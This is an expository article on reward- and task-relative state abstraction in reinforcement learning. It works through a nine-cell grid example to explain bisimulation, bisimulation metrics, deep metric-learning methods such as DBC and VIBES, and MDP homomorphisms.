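# Reward- and task-relative state abstraction in reinforcement learning

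## States, rewards and what it means to ignore a difference

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a chess program, a robot or an animal, can learn to act well from experience and a numerical reward. In most environments the agent meets far more situations than it could learn about one by one, so it has to treat many of them as the same. A rule for doing this is called a state abstraction, and much of the theory concerns which differences between situations the rule can safely ignore.

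*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) illustrates the idea with a hiker walking back to camp. Clouds shift, the breeze picks up and a bird flies past, but none of this matters for crossing the river. For this purpose, Abel reduces the whole forest to six states, including a few regions of the woods, the bridge and the camp. For a birdwatcher on the same path, the bird matters most and the bridge may not matter at all. Both walkers need to notice trees, because walking into one would hurt either of them.

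Suppose two agents share a world but want different things from it. To say precisely whether they should sort its situations in the same way, we need to define what a situation is, what it means to want something, and what it means to ignore a difference.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), covers them in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of the world, $s$, and chooses an action, $a$. The world then moves to a new state, $s'$, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the expected rewards $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much weight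 later rewards get.

States are Markov if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the description of the world rather than on the world itself. The state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

The reward stands for the agent's goal. A robot in a maze might lose a point for every step before it escapes. A chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Abel adopts this hypothesis but adds that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment. Two agents who want different things in the same world, like the two walkers, can then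 be described by two MDPs with the same states, actions and transition probabilities but a different $R$.

An agent that cared only about the next reward would often do badly, since a good payoff now can close off better ones later. What it maximises is therefore the discounted sum of all future rewards,

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes at once, 0.9 if it comes a step later and 0.81 if it comes a step after that. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent is blind to everything beyond the next reward, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it grows more and more farsighted.

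A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$, regardless of $\pi$, and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

Values in neighbouring states hang together. What a state is worth equals the reward the agent expects now plus the discounted worth of wherever it lands next. In symbols this is the Bellman equation:

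$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$. An optimal policy is one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. A finite MDP always has at least one, and if it has several they share the same values, $V^*$. For these the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

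$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

Each state has one such equation, and when $\gamma$ is below 1 the system has exactly one solution. An agent that has the solution can act optimally by looking one step ahead, because the values already include the expected rewards from later steps.

These equations can be solved in principle, but in practice there are too many of them, which is one reason to want fewer states. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that the fastest computers of their day would need thousands of years to solve its Bellman equation.

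### A grid of nine cells

A simple example is a grid with three columns and three rows. The state is the cell the agent occupies, written (column, row), with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom, so (1,1) is the bottom-left cell and (3,3) is the top-right. The actions are up, down, left and right. Each always moves the agent one cell in that direction, except that a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

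Three agents act in copies of this grid with the same walls and moves but different rewards. At each step an agent collects the reward for the cell it is in when it acts, so $R(s,a)$ is just $R(s)$. The column reward is 1 per step in the right column and 0 elsewhere. The row reward is 1 per step in the top row and 0 elsewhere. The corner reward is 1 per step in the top-right cell and 0 elsewhere.

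Under the column reward, an agent in the right column can stay there by pushing against the wall. It then collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, which is the optimal value in that column. From the middle column, the agent earns nothing on the current step and then arrives in the right column, so the optimal value is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. From the left column it is $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. The row reward gives the same three values, one for each row. Under the corner reward, the optimal value falls by a factor of 0.9 for each step between the agent and the corner. Each entry below lists the three cells of a row from left to right.

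| Row of the grid | Column reward | Row reward | Corner reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8.1, 9, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 8.1, 9, 10 |
| Middle | 8.1, 9, 10 | 9, 9, 9 | 7.29, 8.1, 9 |
| Bottom | 8.1, 9, 10 | 8.1, 8.1, 8.1 | 6.56, 7.29, 8.1 |

Action values let the agent compare the actions available in a state. In the centre cell, under the column reward, moving right is worth 9. Moving up or down wastes a step and is worth 8.1, and moving left is worth 7.29. In the right column, up, down and right are all worth 10, so even this small problem has many optimal policies.

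These are the values under an optimal policy. An agent that chose among its four actions at random would do far worse. Solving the first Bellman equation for that policy gives values of about 5.09 in the right column, 2.90 in the middle and 2.01 on the left. Even under this policy, the agent's row doesn't affect its expected return from the column reward.

### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each state to an abstract state, and it may map many states to the same one. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it equivalently as a partition, which divides the states into classes so that each state belongs to exactly one. Two states are in the same class exactly when $\phi$ maps them to the same abstract state. Two abstractions that produce the same classes differ only in the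 names of their abstract states, so for practical purposes they are the same.

On the grid, the function that keeps only the column number reduces nine states to three. In a larger example from Abel, an agent walks down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Its sideways position doesn't affect the best action or the value of a state, so it needs only one abstract state per step along the hallway. This reduces a hallway 5 cells wide and 20 long from 100 states to 20. Anything the agent learns in one cell then applies immediately to the other cells in its class. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* measures such gains across tasks by dividing the expected time to find an optimal policy from scratch by the expected time when the agent can draw on an earlier task.

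Merging states limits an agent's control. Vereecken and colleagues prove that an agent that works only with abstract states must use the same action probabilities in every state of a class. Sometimes this restriction does no harm. "Go right" is optimal in all nine cells under the column reward, so an agent with that reward could merge the entire grid into one class and still act optimally. Under the corner reward it could not. Always going up strands an agent from the left column in the top-left cell, where it gets no reward, and choosing randomly between up and right wastes moves against the walls. Vereecken and colleagues also prove that, in general, one abstraction can allow strictly better policies than another only if it separates some pair of states that the other merges and that a good policy treats differently.

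However, acting well is a rather weak requirement. Most reinforcement learning algorithms find their policies by estimating values, and an agent that lumps all nine cells together cannot represent that some are worth 10 and others 8.1. To represent the values under the column reward, it must distinguish the three columns. How much an agent can ignore therefore depends on both its reward and what it still has to get right.

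It is also not enough for merged states to give the same reward. Under the column reward, the left and middle columns both give zero reward, so suppose we merge their six cells into a single class. An agent in this class that moves right will leave the class if it started in the middle column and stay if it started in the left. Its previous move can reveal which column it is in, which the abstract state does not. After a move left that began inside the class, the agent must be in the left column, and after a move right that began and ended inside the class, it must be in the middle column. The Markov condition therefore fails, as it does in a five-state example that Vereecken and colleagues construct.

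One can work around this problem by averaging over the cells in the class. If the six cells count equally, a move right leaves the class with probability one half, and the Bellman equation for the averaged model gives the class a value of about 8.18. This is slightly too high for the left column and much too low for the middle one. Abel allows that such a model can be wrong and still useful. Bisimulation, a stricter standard, allows states to be merged only if they have the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to each class.

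Some abstractions ignore more differences than others. One partition is finer than another, or a refinement of it, if it separates every pair of states that the other separates, and possibly more. The finest partition of the grid puts each of the nine cells in its own class, and the coarsest puts them all in one. The partitions into columns and into rows lie between these two.

But neither of those two refines the other, because cells (1,1) and (1,2) share a column but not a row, while (1,1) and (2,1) share a row but not a column. Two agents' abstractions can therefore differ in two ways. One agent may draw every distinction the other does and some more, in which case it could follow everything the other keeps track of. Or their classes may cut across each other, so that each agent discards a distinction the other relies on.

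### Three views

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car in a busy city. To navigate, the car needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles, but not the colour of the buildings or the kind of trees along the road. The colours would matter if the car were sent out to photograph façades. Echchahed and Castro classify learning methods partly by whether a task's rewards influence what the agent represents and whether the representation serves one task or several. These two distinctions correspond roughly to two of the three views about what determines the right abstraction for a capable learner.

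Views differ on which distinctions an agent should keep. On one view, it should keep those that bear on its own reward and drop the rest, so the column agent should see columns and the row agent should see rows. Others hold that the choice depends on the range of tasks, because a learner that may face many different rewards should keep whatever any of them would require. A third view is that the choice depends on the structure of the world, which makes certain summaries, known as natural abstractions, useful to a wide variety of learners whatever their goals.

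## Grouping states by reward and consequences: bisimulation

The view that an agent's reward determines its abstraction has an exact theory behind it. The central notion, bisimulation, comes from the study of concurrent systems, where Robin Milner and David Park introduced it around 1980 as a test of whether two systems behave alike. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig worked it out for Markov decision processes in a paper of 2003, and Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, restate their definition. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class satisfy, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

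$$R(s,a)=R(t,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid t,a).$$

The first condition compares immediate rewards. The second compares the probabilities of moving to each class, rather than to each state. Two states can therefore belong to the same class even if they lead to different states, provided those next states are equivalent.

The definition is circular because the condition on the classes refers to the classes themselves, so many groupings can satisfy it. Putting every state in its own class always satisfies it, but doesn't reduce the number of states. The useful grouping is the coarsest one, which is unique for every finite MDP. Two states are bisimilar if this grouping puts them in the same class.

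An agent can plan in the smaller MDP whose states are these classes, and an optimal policy for that MDP is also optimal in the original. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) prove a more general result in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. If a map from one system to another preserves the agent's observations, including rewards, and the one-step dynamics, then anything that can be defined step by step carries over between the two systems, including value functions, safety conditions and distances between states.

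### Finding the classes on the grid

Partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation by starting with a coarse partition of the states and splitting its classes. It first groups states that give the same reward for every action. If two states in a class have different probabilities of reaching some class under the same action, it splits their class according to those probabilities. It stops when no class needs splitting. The procedure never separates two bisimilar states. They start in the same class because their rewards agree. As long as every class is a union of bisimulation classes, they also reach each class with equal probability under every action, so no split separates them.

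Under the column reward, the nine cells start in two classes, the right column and the other six cells. Moving right takes the agent out of the six-cell class from the middle column but not from the left, so that class splits into two columns. Each action now changes the agent's column in the same way from every cell of a given column, so the procedure stops at three classes. Under the row reward, the procedure runs the same way with "up" in place of "right" and ends with the three rows as classes.

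Under the corner reward, no states merge. The first round after the start separates (2,3), which reaches the corner by moving right, and (3,2), which reaches it by moving up. Two more rounds separate the rest. The grid is symmetric across its diagonal, but bisimulation doesn't merge mirrored states because it compares states under the same action. MDP homomorphisms can merge them because they allow actions to be relabeled.

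If all nine cells are equally likely, knowing the column leaves the three rows equally likely. The column agent's and row agent's abstract states therefore carry no information about each other, and together they identify the cell.

The column reward alone only divides the grid in two, and separating left from middle also requires the moves. But the moves separate cells only when rewards differ somewhere in the grid, so if every cell gave zero reward, the coarsest bisimulation would be a single class, however intricate the maze.

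### Coarser groupings and what they lose

Bisimulation preserves even the consequences of actions that no sensible agent would take. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman, 2006) arranges abstractions in a hierarchy by how much they preserve. Bisimulation, which the paper calls model-irrelevance, is the finest of the five in the table below, and each of the others permits at least as much merging as the one above it. The last two columns give the smallest number of classes that each abstraction allows on the grid.

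| Abstraction | What merged states must share | Column reward | Corner reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards and chances of reaching each class | 3 | 9 |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | Action values under every policy that treats merged states alike | 3 | 9 |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Optimal action values, for all actions | 3 | 9 |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | 3 | 7 |
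| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | An optimal action | 1 | 2 |

With $Q^*$-irrelevance, the agent can still rank all its actions but may be unable to evaluate a policy that isn't optimal. With $a^*$-irrelevance, it keeps the best action and its value but can lose the values of the other actions. Under the corner reward, for instance, cells (1,3) and (2,2) can merge because moving right is optimal in both and worth 8.1. With $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the agent keeps only the best action. The corner reward then needs just two classes, one for the two lower cells of the right column, where the agent goes up, and one for all the other cells, where it goes right.

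Under the column reward, $\pi^*$-irrelevance allows a single class, which can represent the optimal policy "always right", but an agent may be unable to learn that policy from it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate for an action towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best next action. Suppose the agent explores at random, so that in the long run it visits all cells equally often. The reward depends on the cell in which the agent acts, so every action brings a reward of 1 a third of the time. With only one class, there is one estimate per action. Each estimate tends to $\tfrac13 + 0.9 \times$ the largest estimate, which gives 3.33 for all four actions, so the agent has no reason to prefer right to left.

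An agent that averaged whole returns instead of single steps would find a difference between moving right and moving left. If it moves at random after the first step, a first move right is worth about 4.26 on average over the nine cells, and a first move left about 2.41. The problem therefore comes from combining a coarse abstraction with an algorithm that relies on the abstract state to carry information from one step to the next. Bisimulation guarantees that the abstract state carries this information.

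Accepting small errors is another way to merge more states. Approximate abstractions, which David Abel and co-workers studied and Le Lan and colleagues also describe, merge states when some quantity differs by at most a threshold $\eta$. Suppose the quantity is $Q^*$, and the agent picks in each class the action that is best for one representative state. In any other state in the class, this action's value is at most $\eta$ below its value in the representative, and the value of the state's own best action is at most $\eta$ above that action's value in the representative. Each choice therefore loses at most $2\eta$ compared with the best action. If the agent chooses this way at every step, the total discounted loss is at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\eta$ on the grid.

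### From classes to distances

Exact bisimulation can separate states over very small differences in reward. If the column reward in cell (3,1) drops from 1 to 0.999, refinement produces nine classes instead of three. The bottom cell of the right column now differs from the two above it, and the middle cell differs from the top one because a move down from it leads to the bottom cell. The cells in each of the other two columns are then separated too, because moves to the right lead to cells in different classes. Any estimate of rewards from data has errors of this size, so a learner that required exact equality would hardly ever merge states.

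In 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. In the form that Le Lan and colleagues give, with unit weight on the reward, it satisfies

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big).$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. When transitions are deterministic, as on the grid, it is the distance between the two next states. The unknown $d$ appears on both sides, as values do in the Bellman equation, and can likewise be found by iteration, starting with all distances at zero and repeatedly substituting the latest distances into the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the distances converge to a single solution, the bisimulation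 metric. It is zero exactly for bisimilar states. In the perturbed grid, taking the same actions from two cells of the same column gives rewards that never differ by more than 0.001 per step, so the distance between the cells is at most $0.001/(1-\gamma)=0.01$, and a learner can safely treat them as one.

The metric also limits how far apart values can be:

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t).$$

We can prove this by induction, updating values and distances together in rounds, with both starting at zero. If the bound holds after $n$ rounds, moving probability from one next-state distribution to the other changes the expected value by at most the transport cost. So for each action, the two states' one-step values differ by at most the reward gap plus $\gamma$ times that cost. Their maxima over actions differ by at most the largest of these amounts, which is the distance after $n+1$ rounds.

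This bound is very loose on the grid. Under the column reward, the middle and right columns differ in reward by 1, and an agent that keeps moving up or down stays in its column forever, so the gap recurs at every step. This gives $d=1+0.9d$, or $d=10$. The left and middle columns give the same reward, but moving right from them leads to the middle and right columns, so their distance is $0.9\times10=9$. The left and right columns are also 10 apart. The values of these three pairs differ by only 1, 0.9 and 1.9, respectively. The distances are larger because the distance takes the maximum over actions, so it depends on whichever action keeps the difference going longest, even if that action only pushes the agent against a wall.

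Pablo Samuel Castro removed this pessimism in 2020 by fixing a policy $\pi$ and averaging over its actions. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, write the result as

$$d_\pi(s,t)=|r^\pi_s-r^\pi_t|+\gamma\,W_{d_\pi}(P^\pi_s,P^\pi_t),$$

where $r^\pi_s$ is the expected reward in $s$ under the policy and $P^\pi_s$ is the distribution of the next state. This distance bounds differences in $V^\pi$ in the same way. Under "always right", the middle and right columns differ by 1 now and both agents are in the right column from then on, so the distance is 1. The left and middle columns are $0.9\times1=0.9$ apart, and left and right are $1+0.9\times1=1.9$ apart.

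| Pair of columns | Gap in optimal value | Metric of Ferns and co-workers | Castro, "always right" | Castro, random moves | Castro, "always left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and right | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1 |
| Left and middle | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Left and right | 1.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 3.08 | 1 |

For each of these three policies, the distances equal the differences in value under that policy. This holds because, in this grid, the same move never takes an agent in a better column to a worse place than it takes an agent in a worse column. In general, the distance can be larger than the difference in value.

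The last column shows the drawback of this precision. An agent that always goes left collects no reward from either the left or the middle column, so the distance between them is zero. It would therefore merge two columns that have different values under the optimal policy. The abstraction now depends on how well the agent already behaves, as well as on its reward.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also bound the error in values caused by merging nearby states. If merged states are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and the metric uses unit reward weight and the agent's own discount factor, the values in the merged model are off by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For the middle and right columns, which are 1 apart under "always right", the bound is 10. If the two columns are weighted equally, the merged class earns 0.5 per step and has a value of 5, while the true values are 9 and 10. The errors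 of 4 and 5 are within the bound but large enough to matter.

### Teaching a network the distance

A table of pairwise distances is out of the question when states are camera images. In *Deep Bisimulation for Control*, or DBC, the method that Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, proposed, a neural network called an encoder turns each image into a vector $z$. Training pushes the distance between two vectors towards the distance that Castro's equation prescribes. For two remembered situations $i$ and $j$, the network minimises

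$$\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

A second network, $\hat P$, predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next vector, because $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, has a simple formula for Gaussians. After each step in the environment, the algorithm updates the policy, the encoder and the predictor in turn, so the target distance changes as the agent improves.

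Unlike some other methods, DBC does not require its encoder to reproduce the image. A network that has to reproduce a scene must store even irrelevant details, such as clouds. Zhang and colleagues tested whether avoiding reconstruction helped by putting moving backgrounds behind simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of movement tasks. With plain backgrounds, a method based on reconstruction generally did best. DBC's performance held steady when coloured circles drifted behind the robot, and it did substantially better than the alternatives when the background was natural video.

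DBC was also tested on a highway driving task built in the CARLA simulator, with five roof cameras and twenty other vehicles. It drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a special representation. DeepMDP, which trains its vectors to predict the reward and the next vector, averaged 107. DBC covered 100 metres in 24% of episodes, compared with 12% for SAC and 17% for DeepMDP, though DeepMDP's crashes were less severe. An encoder DBC trained on a walking task also worked for standing and running, which depend on much the same features of the body.

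At the time this looked like strong support for the metric, but later comparisons were much less kind to DBC.

### When rewards seldom differ

One weakness follows directly from the equation. Call the largest policy-relative distance $D$, the largest gap in expected reward $\Delta$, and the weights on the reward and transition terms $c_R$ and $c_T$. No Wasserstein term can exceed $D$, so $D\le c_R\Delta+c_TD$, and therefore

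$$D\le\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\Delta.$$

If every reward the agent has seen is zero, the estimated distances all shrink to zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong traced a failure of DBC to this dependence on rewards. In a task with rare rewards, an agent that is still exploring sees almost only zero rewards, so the encoder maps different situations to the same point before the agent has found out why they differ. A policy that receives only the encoder's output then can't act differently in them. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also found the opposite failure, in which the encoder's output vectors grow without limit.

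They capped the size of the vectors and added two sources of information that don't come from the task's reward: a bonus for reaching situations that the predictor gets wrong, and a training signal for working out which action led from one situation to the next. The new method coped better with sparse rewards and solved tasks with visual distractions on which earlier methods failed. But this fix is awkward for the idea that the reward alone should shape the representation, because the agent had to keep track of things that might not matter for its reward before it could find out what did.

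Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, instead replaced the gap between observed rewards with the gap between random draws from a learned reward predictor. The expected distance never falls to zero because the predictor's variance never does. This rules out the collapse by construction, but the guarantee comes from noise, which separates all states alike, whether or not their futures differ. Useful separation must come from what the predictor learns about later rewards, and in practice it seems to learn enough. With a bonus for novelty measured by the same metric, the method reached success rates of 87.9% and 98.4% on two difficult robot-arm tasks, Stick-pull and Push-back, and outperformed every baseline on all six tasks tested. Without the bonus, predicted rewards still worked better than observed ones on most of the three tasks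 examined.

Castro's distance can also be zero between states that call for different actions. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two states in which the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1. The action with reward 1 is different in each state. The average rewards are equal, and Castro's distance between the states is zero. The states do have the same value under this policy, but an agent that merged them would have to choose the same way in both. The proposed revision samples an action in each state and averages the absolute difference between the two rewards, which gives one half here. But the same calculation gives an average reward gap of one half between each state and itself, so the result isn't purely a measure of how much two states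 differ. The revision also adjusts the balance between present rewards and later differences during training.

Zhang and colleagues made these changes to two existing metric methods, MICo and SimSR, and tested them on nine visual control tasks, using DrQ-v2 as the base algorithm. The original versions had each done worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine tasks. The revised MICo beat it on eight, and the revised SimSR beat it on all nine. On one task, Reacher Hard, SimSR's score rose from 95 to 857 out of 1,000. Each result averages only three training runs, but the improvement is consistent.

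### Does the metric do the work?

Most of these methods train the encoder on several objectives at once, so a good score doesn't show which of them helped. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these objectives. They compared five metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP on 20 tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images, under many kinds of noise, for 370 configurations in all. DBC consistently came last. SAC and DeepMDP, which learn no metric, were strong competitors. The greyscale videos that earlier studies had used as distractors were hardly more difficult for them than a plain background.

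Luo and colleagues directly measured how well an encoder filters out noise. They compared the distance between its encodings of the same situation under different noise with the distance between its encodings of situations in general. They then trained an encoder on the metric objective alone, while a separate SAC agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next output. Adding the metric objective to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement.

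Layer normalisation, a routine step that keeps the network's internal values on a common scale, often mattered more. It raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 on a task that involves turning a spinning object to a target angle. There are some theoretical reasons for the metric's poor performance. Castro's metric isn't guaranteed to ignore noise, even under an optimal policy, because such a policy may use the background to choose between equally good actions. The methods also use rewards that older policies collected to compute distances for the current policy.

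These results are evidence against using distances as a training target, but much weaker evidence against bisimulation itself. Givan, Dean and Greig's definition requires an abstract state to predict the reward and the next abstract state. DeepMDP trains for both directly, and it did well.

These experiments are also limited in what they can show about the role of reward, because a video playing behind a robot is irrelevant to every task the robot could have. An encoder that ignores the video might do so because of the reward or because it tracks only what the robot can affect. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction improved the filtering only slightly, which fits the second explanation. A sharper test would give two agents rewards that conflict in the way the column and row rewards do, and compare which distinctions each agent drops.

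### Learning the classes directly

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, introduced VIBES, a method that does not use distances. Its encoder compresses everything the agent has observed into an abstract state. One network predicts the reward from this state, and another predicts the next abstract state. A third network, the adversary, also predicts the next abstract state, but from the full history. If the adversary predicts it better than the network given only the abstract state, the encoder has discarded relevant information, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. Freed and colleagues prove that if the encoder and predictors can represent a perfect solution, and the data cover all histories and actions, then the best solution groups histories into a bisimulation.

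The theorem doesn't guarantee a coarse bisimulation, because an encoder that keeps all the information in its input also meets the theorem's conditions. The pressure to discard information comes from a separate design choice, a fixed amount of noise in the abstract state, which limits how much information the state can hold.

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on the Distracting Control Suite, in which videos play in the background, the robot changes colour and the camera moves. Averaged over six tasks, VIBES scored 701, compared with 599 for HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method, and 68 for DBC. VIBES scored 606 without its adversary and 417 when image reconstruction replaced the adversary. Its lead was largest on Reacher-easy, where an arm has to touch a target, with a score of 930 against 598 for the best earlier method. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods favour what the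 agent can influence, which doesn't include the target's position, since that changes between episodes. The reward depends on that position, so a bisimulation has to keep it. This result is better evidence for the role of reward than results with background videos, although VIBES did equally well on Reacher-easy without the adversary.

They also looked at which situations the encoder places close together. On Reacher-easy, the nearest neighbours of a scene were often the same arrangement of arm and target rotated about the centre. These scenes are equivalent because the same joint movements solve both. In a cube-lifting task with photographs of rooms as backgrounds, only 8% of a scene's nearest neighbours shared its room, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, which learns by reconstruction, and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 still lifted the cube about as well, but with three times as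 many parameters. Discarding the room saved capacity, but a larger network could perform well without discarding it.

Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the abstraction is relative to a single reward, so the agent must learn a new abstraction when the reward changes.

Even with a fixed reward, the states an agent must distinguish also depend on what it can do. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, consider agents that plan with skills, each lasting many steps, instead of single actions. A driver who plans single turns needs to know the current lane, but one who plans with a skill such as "drive to the shop" needs only a rough location, because the skill deals with lanes along the way. They define bisimulation over skills by comparing states on the total reward during each skill and the chances of ending in each class. They prove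 that when an agent plans only with longer skills composed from shorter ones, its coarsest bisimulation is at least as coarse as the one for the shorter skills.

It need not be strictly coarser. On the grid with the column reward, moving right twice earns 0 from the left column, 0.9 from the middle and 1.9 from the right, so an agent that plans in pairs of moves still needs to distinguish all three columns.

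Longer skills made the abstraction coarser in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. Huang and colleagues trained separate models with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps, using the same maze and reward for all four. They limited how many bits the abstract state could carry and measured how well another network could recover the robot's position and posture from it. The network recovered position with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 is perfect) with 20-step skills and 56 bits, compared with 0.90 with 5-step skills and 121 bits. The longer skills let the planner drop the speeds of individual joints, which affect the next few steps but not where the robot ends up.

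## Matching situations by relabelling actions: MDP homomorphisms

Under the corner reward, bisimulation separates cells (2,3) and (3,2) only because the move that reaches the corner is called "right" in one and "up" in the other, although these labels are just names for the agent's actions.

Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto removed this dependence on labels in 2001. Under their definition, two states match if every action in one has a counterpart in the other, possibly under a different name, with the same reward and the same probability of leading to each class. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, develops the theory in full.

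### Two maps instead of one

An MDP homomorphism maps a large MDP onto a smaller one. It consists of a function $\phi$, which sends each state to an abstract state, and a separate function $g_s$ for each state $s$, which sends the actions in $s$ to abstract actions. Every abstract state must stand for at least one state, and every action available in $\phi(s)$ must stand for at least one action in $s$. With $\bar R$ and $\bar P$ for the rewards and transition probabilities of the smaller MDP, the two conditions are

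$$\bar R(\phi(s),g_s(a))=R(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar P(x\mid \phi(s),g_s(a))=\sum_{t:\,\phi(t)=x}P(t\mid s,a)$$

for every state $s$, action $a$ and abstract state $x$. If every $g_s$ leaves the actions as they are, these are the conditions for bisimulation.

Ravindran proves that a homomorphism preserves optimal action values:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\bar Q^*(\phi(s),g_s(a)).$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. With one step left, the value of an action is just its reward, and the first condition makes the two sides equal. Now suppose they are equal with $m$ steps left. Every abstract action stands for some real one, so the best value in a state equals the best value in its abstract state, and all states in a class share it. The values with $m+1$ steps left then depend only on the reward and the probability of reaching each class. The two conditions preserve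 both, so the two sides are equal again. As $m$ grows, these values converge to the optimal ones.

An agent can therefore solve the small problem and carry the solution back, a step known as lifting. If $\bar\pi$ is a policy for the small MDP, the lifted policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar\pi(g_s(a)\mid\phi(s))}{\text{number of actions in } s \text{ with the same image as } a}.$$

When several real actions map to the same abstract action, the lifted policy splits that action's probability equally among them, although any other split would work as well. If $\bar\pi$ is optimal, so is $\pi$, because real actions that map to a highest-valued abstract action also have the highest value in the real state.

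### Six classes for the corner reward

Reflecting the grid in the diagonal from bottom left to top right sends cell $(i,j)$ to $(j,i)$ and leaves the rewarded corner in place. If we also swap right with up and left with down, the swapped move from a cell's mirror image leads to the mirror image of the original destination. Merging each cell with its mirror image gives six classes, labelled A to F.

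| Row of the grid | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | D | B | A |
| Middle | E | C | B |
| Bottom | F | E | D |

No homomorphism can reduce the grid to fewer states. The best candidates for a further merger are C and D, which are both two steps from the corner and both worth 8.1. But an agent in D can push against a wall and stay in D, while every move from C, the centre, leads to B or E, so no action in C matches the wall push. The saving is a little larger in state–action pairs, of which the grid has 36 and the small problem 17.

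In the small problem, the best action in D is the one that leads to B. It lifts to "right" in the top-left cell and "up" in the bottom-right. In the centre, "right" and "up" both lead to B and share one abstract action, so the lifted policy chooses each with probability 1/2.

When planning, the agent can ignore which side of the diagonal it is on, because the side does not affect the value of its situation, but it needs to know the side when it moves. If it saw only the letter B, it could not tell whether to go right or up. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on compositional semantics, make this division between planning and acting explicit by splitting a homomorphism into an abstraction of states and an interface that translates actions according to what the agent observes.

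### The reward decides which symmetries hold

A symmetry of an MDP is a one-to-one homomorphism from the MDP to itself. Without a reward, the square grid has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the identity, and four reflections. A reward usually breaks most of them. With the corner reward, only the identity and the reflection across the diagonal through that corner remain.

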